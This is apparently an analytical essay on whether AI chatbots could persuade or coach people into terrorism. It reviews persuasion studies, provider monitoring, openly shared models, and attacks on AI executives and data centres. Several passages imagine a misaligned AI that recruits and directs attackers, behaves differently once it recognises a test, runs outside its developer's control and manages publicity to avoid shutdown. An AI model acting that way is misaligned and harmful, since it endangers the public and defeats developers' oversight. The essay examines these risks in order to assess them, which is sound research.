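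*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment to harmful persuasion. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory made people believe it more but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards, even though writing a post is a far smaller step than violence. Corrections could reverse the change in belief, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

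An AI may have one advantage over a human recruiter. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person, even though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. They apparently saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. But one of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people are likely to resist harder when asked to kill.

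A modest average effect could also greatly increase the very small number of people willing to attack. Suppose that willingness to attack follows a bell curve, and that only people more than five standard deviations above the mean, about 3 in 10 million, ever act. The open conversation about economic policy moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If everybody's willingness to attack rose by that much, about six times as many people would pass the threshold. A rise of 0.034 standard deviations, the covert chatbot's effect, would increase their number by about a fifth. Nobody has shown that willingness to attack follows this curve, or that it moves as an opinion on economic policy does, so the calculation only illustrates the possibility.

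Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar limitation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign that AI swung the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that people in experiments have already agreed to listen. When one campaign sent voters messages from a chatbot, 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three in every thousand voters messaged, too few to help a campaign much. A violent movement can do great damage with far fewer people, so the failure of AI persuasion in elections is only weak reassurance about terrorism.

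### Would an AI do better than a virtual planner?

The most obvious difference is that an AI could coach far more people. The Islamic State's English-language coaching depended on about a dozen people, and air strikes killed the best of them. Copies of one AI model could hold a very large number of conversations at once, in many languages and for as long as users kept replying. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. An AI would probably also give more sensible instructions than Hussain did.

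An AI would still share the planners' other weaknesses. The people most open to a stranger's encouragement to kill were often troubled or incompetent, and better advice would not make them reliable attackers. An AI that reached more people might reach even less committed ones. Volunteers would presumably still tell friends and relatives about their plans, as most lone actors have done in some form.

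Planners repeatedly mistook FBI informants for comrades, and an AI that received only text would also find it hard to know whom it was dealing with. Its developers can also pose as willing volunteers thousands of times before they release it, which nobody could do with Hussain. These tests are less useful if the AI can recognise them and behave differently.

If human planners coached 100 volunteers and 89 per cent of the plots failed, the rate that Dass found for the Islamic State, 11 attacks would succeed. If an AI coached 10,000 people and the same share of plots failed, 1,100 would succeed, and the authorities would have to stop 99.89 per cent of the plots to bring the number back down to 11. Police forces could not expand their surveillance a hundredfold, but the AI's provider could expand automated monitoring that much because it grows with the number of conversations.

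An AI that coaches many volunteers is very unlike leaderless resistance. Beam wanted cells so separate that an informer in one could not endanger the others. When thousands of conversations with one model are on one company's servers, the discovery of a single plot could lead the company to search for all the others and change or withdraw the model. The FBI could not read the Garland gunman's encrypted messages, but a provider can usually read its users' conversations, and the Windsor intruder's were available to the court.

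Monitoring works only if somebody acts on what it finds. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over messages about violence but did not tell the police, because it judged that no threat was imminent. In February 2026 that user killed eight people, most of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge. Like relatives and officials who hear worrying remarks, providers have to judge which speakers might act on them, and they have many more speakers to judge.

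Monitoring also does not cover models that people run on their own computers. In May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It warns that many independent developers have little incentive to add safeguards. Most of these models are probably much weaker than the leading commercial ones. The argument about a single point of failure would not apply to a capable misaligned AI running outside its developer's control.

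Even then, the AI would have a severe principal-agent problem, because it would know only what the volunteer chose to report. The Islamic State had shipped the Sydney brothers most of a bomb, and one of them still lied to his planner about why it never got onto the plane. An AI could praise a volunteer and perhaps pay him, but it would have trouble punishing or correcting him in time. Publicity would also be more dangerous for an AI than for most movements. If people learned that it had incited a murder, its developer would have strong reason to shut it down, so a volunteer who attacked too soon could ruin whatever the AI was trying to achieve.

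### Could an AI offer company and standing?

Movements give their volunteers more than instructions. For a significant number of attackers in Europe, violence has become a way to gain identity, recognition and belonging, according to World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026), which summarises Europol's latest terrorism report. A companion app accepts everybody, including people like the many lone actors who looked for comrades and found none who would accept them.

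Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, has warned that "terrorist chatbots" could radicalise people in a new way, according to a GNET article. He bases this partly on the popularity of sexual chatbots. The article questions how much evidence there is for his forecast, and popularity is a weak argument, since nearly all the people who enjoy a romantic chatbot want romance. CSIS likewise thinks that an AI could act as a mentor or confidant to a potential attacker, but adds that most isolated people never become terrorists.

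The Windsor case shows that a chatbot's company can matter to an attacker. If a lonely man confides his plot to a chatbot instead of a sister or a colleague, the people around him may lose one of their few chances to notice it, although the chatbot's provider gains one.

Standing is harder for an AI to supply. Terrorgram's title of "saint" conferred status only because other extremists recognised it. A chatbot's praise cannot raise one person above others if anyone can get it by asking. An AI could in principle run accounts that imitate an admiring crowd. But Tadepalli notes that operators of foreign influence campaigns had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and they gained almost no real audience. An AI seems more likely to reinforce the standing that an existing movement offers than to replace it.

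The same qualities could help a chatbot restrain people. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, large changes of belief were more common after arguments against conspiracy theories than after arguments for them. People may tell software about violent fantasies they would never confess to a friend, and a well-designed system could discourage them or direct them to help. Researchers will have trouble counting attacks prevented this way, as they do with attacks that friends prevented.

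### AI as a grievance

AI may matter more as a target than as something that sends attackers. ICCT points to research on how AI could create grievances, for instance through job losses or social isolation, and new targets, such as data centres and the heads of AI companies.

Two incidents in April 2026 fit this view. On 6 April someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly walked to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. He was reportedly carrying the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end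 in human extinction.

When somebody loses a job or a benefit payment because of an automated system, it may be impossible to name the person who made the decision. People can then turn their anger on whoever is visible, such as a famous executive or the local politician who approved a building. Rushdie's case and the hackers' lists also suggest that famous targets draw more attackers than obscure ones.

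A grievance requires only a technology that many people fear or resent. It can form without a persuasive chatbot or a misaligned AI, even among people who avoid AI altogether. Earlier opponents of technology, from the Luddites to the Unabomber and the Earth Liberation Front, found their own reasons to attack machines or the people behind them. On the public record so far, attacks on people connected with AI are a more immediate danger than attacks ordered by an AI, though two incidents in one week are too few to establish a trend.

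Governments could make this danger worse by treating opposition to AI as a sign of extremism. Fear of unemployment, surveillance or catastrophe is often reasonable, and nearly everyone who feels it stays peaceful.
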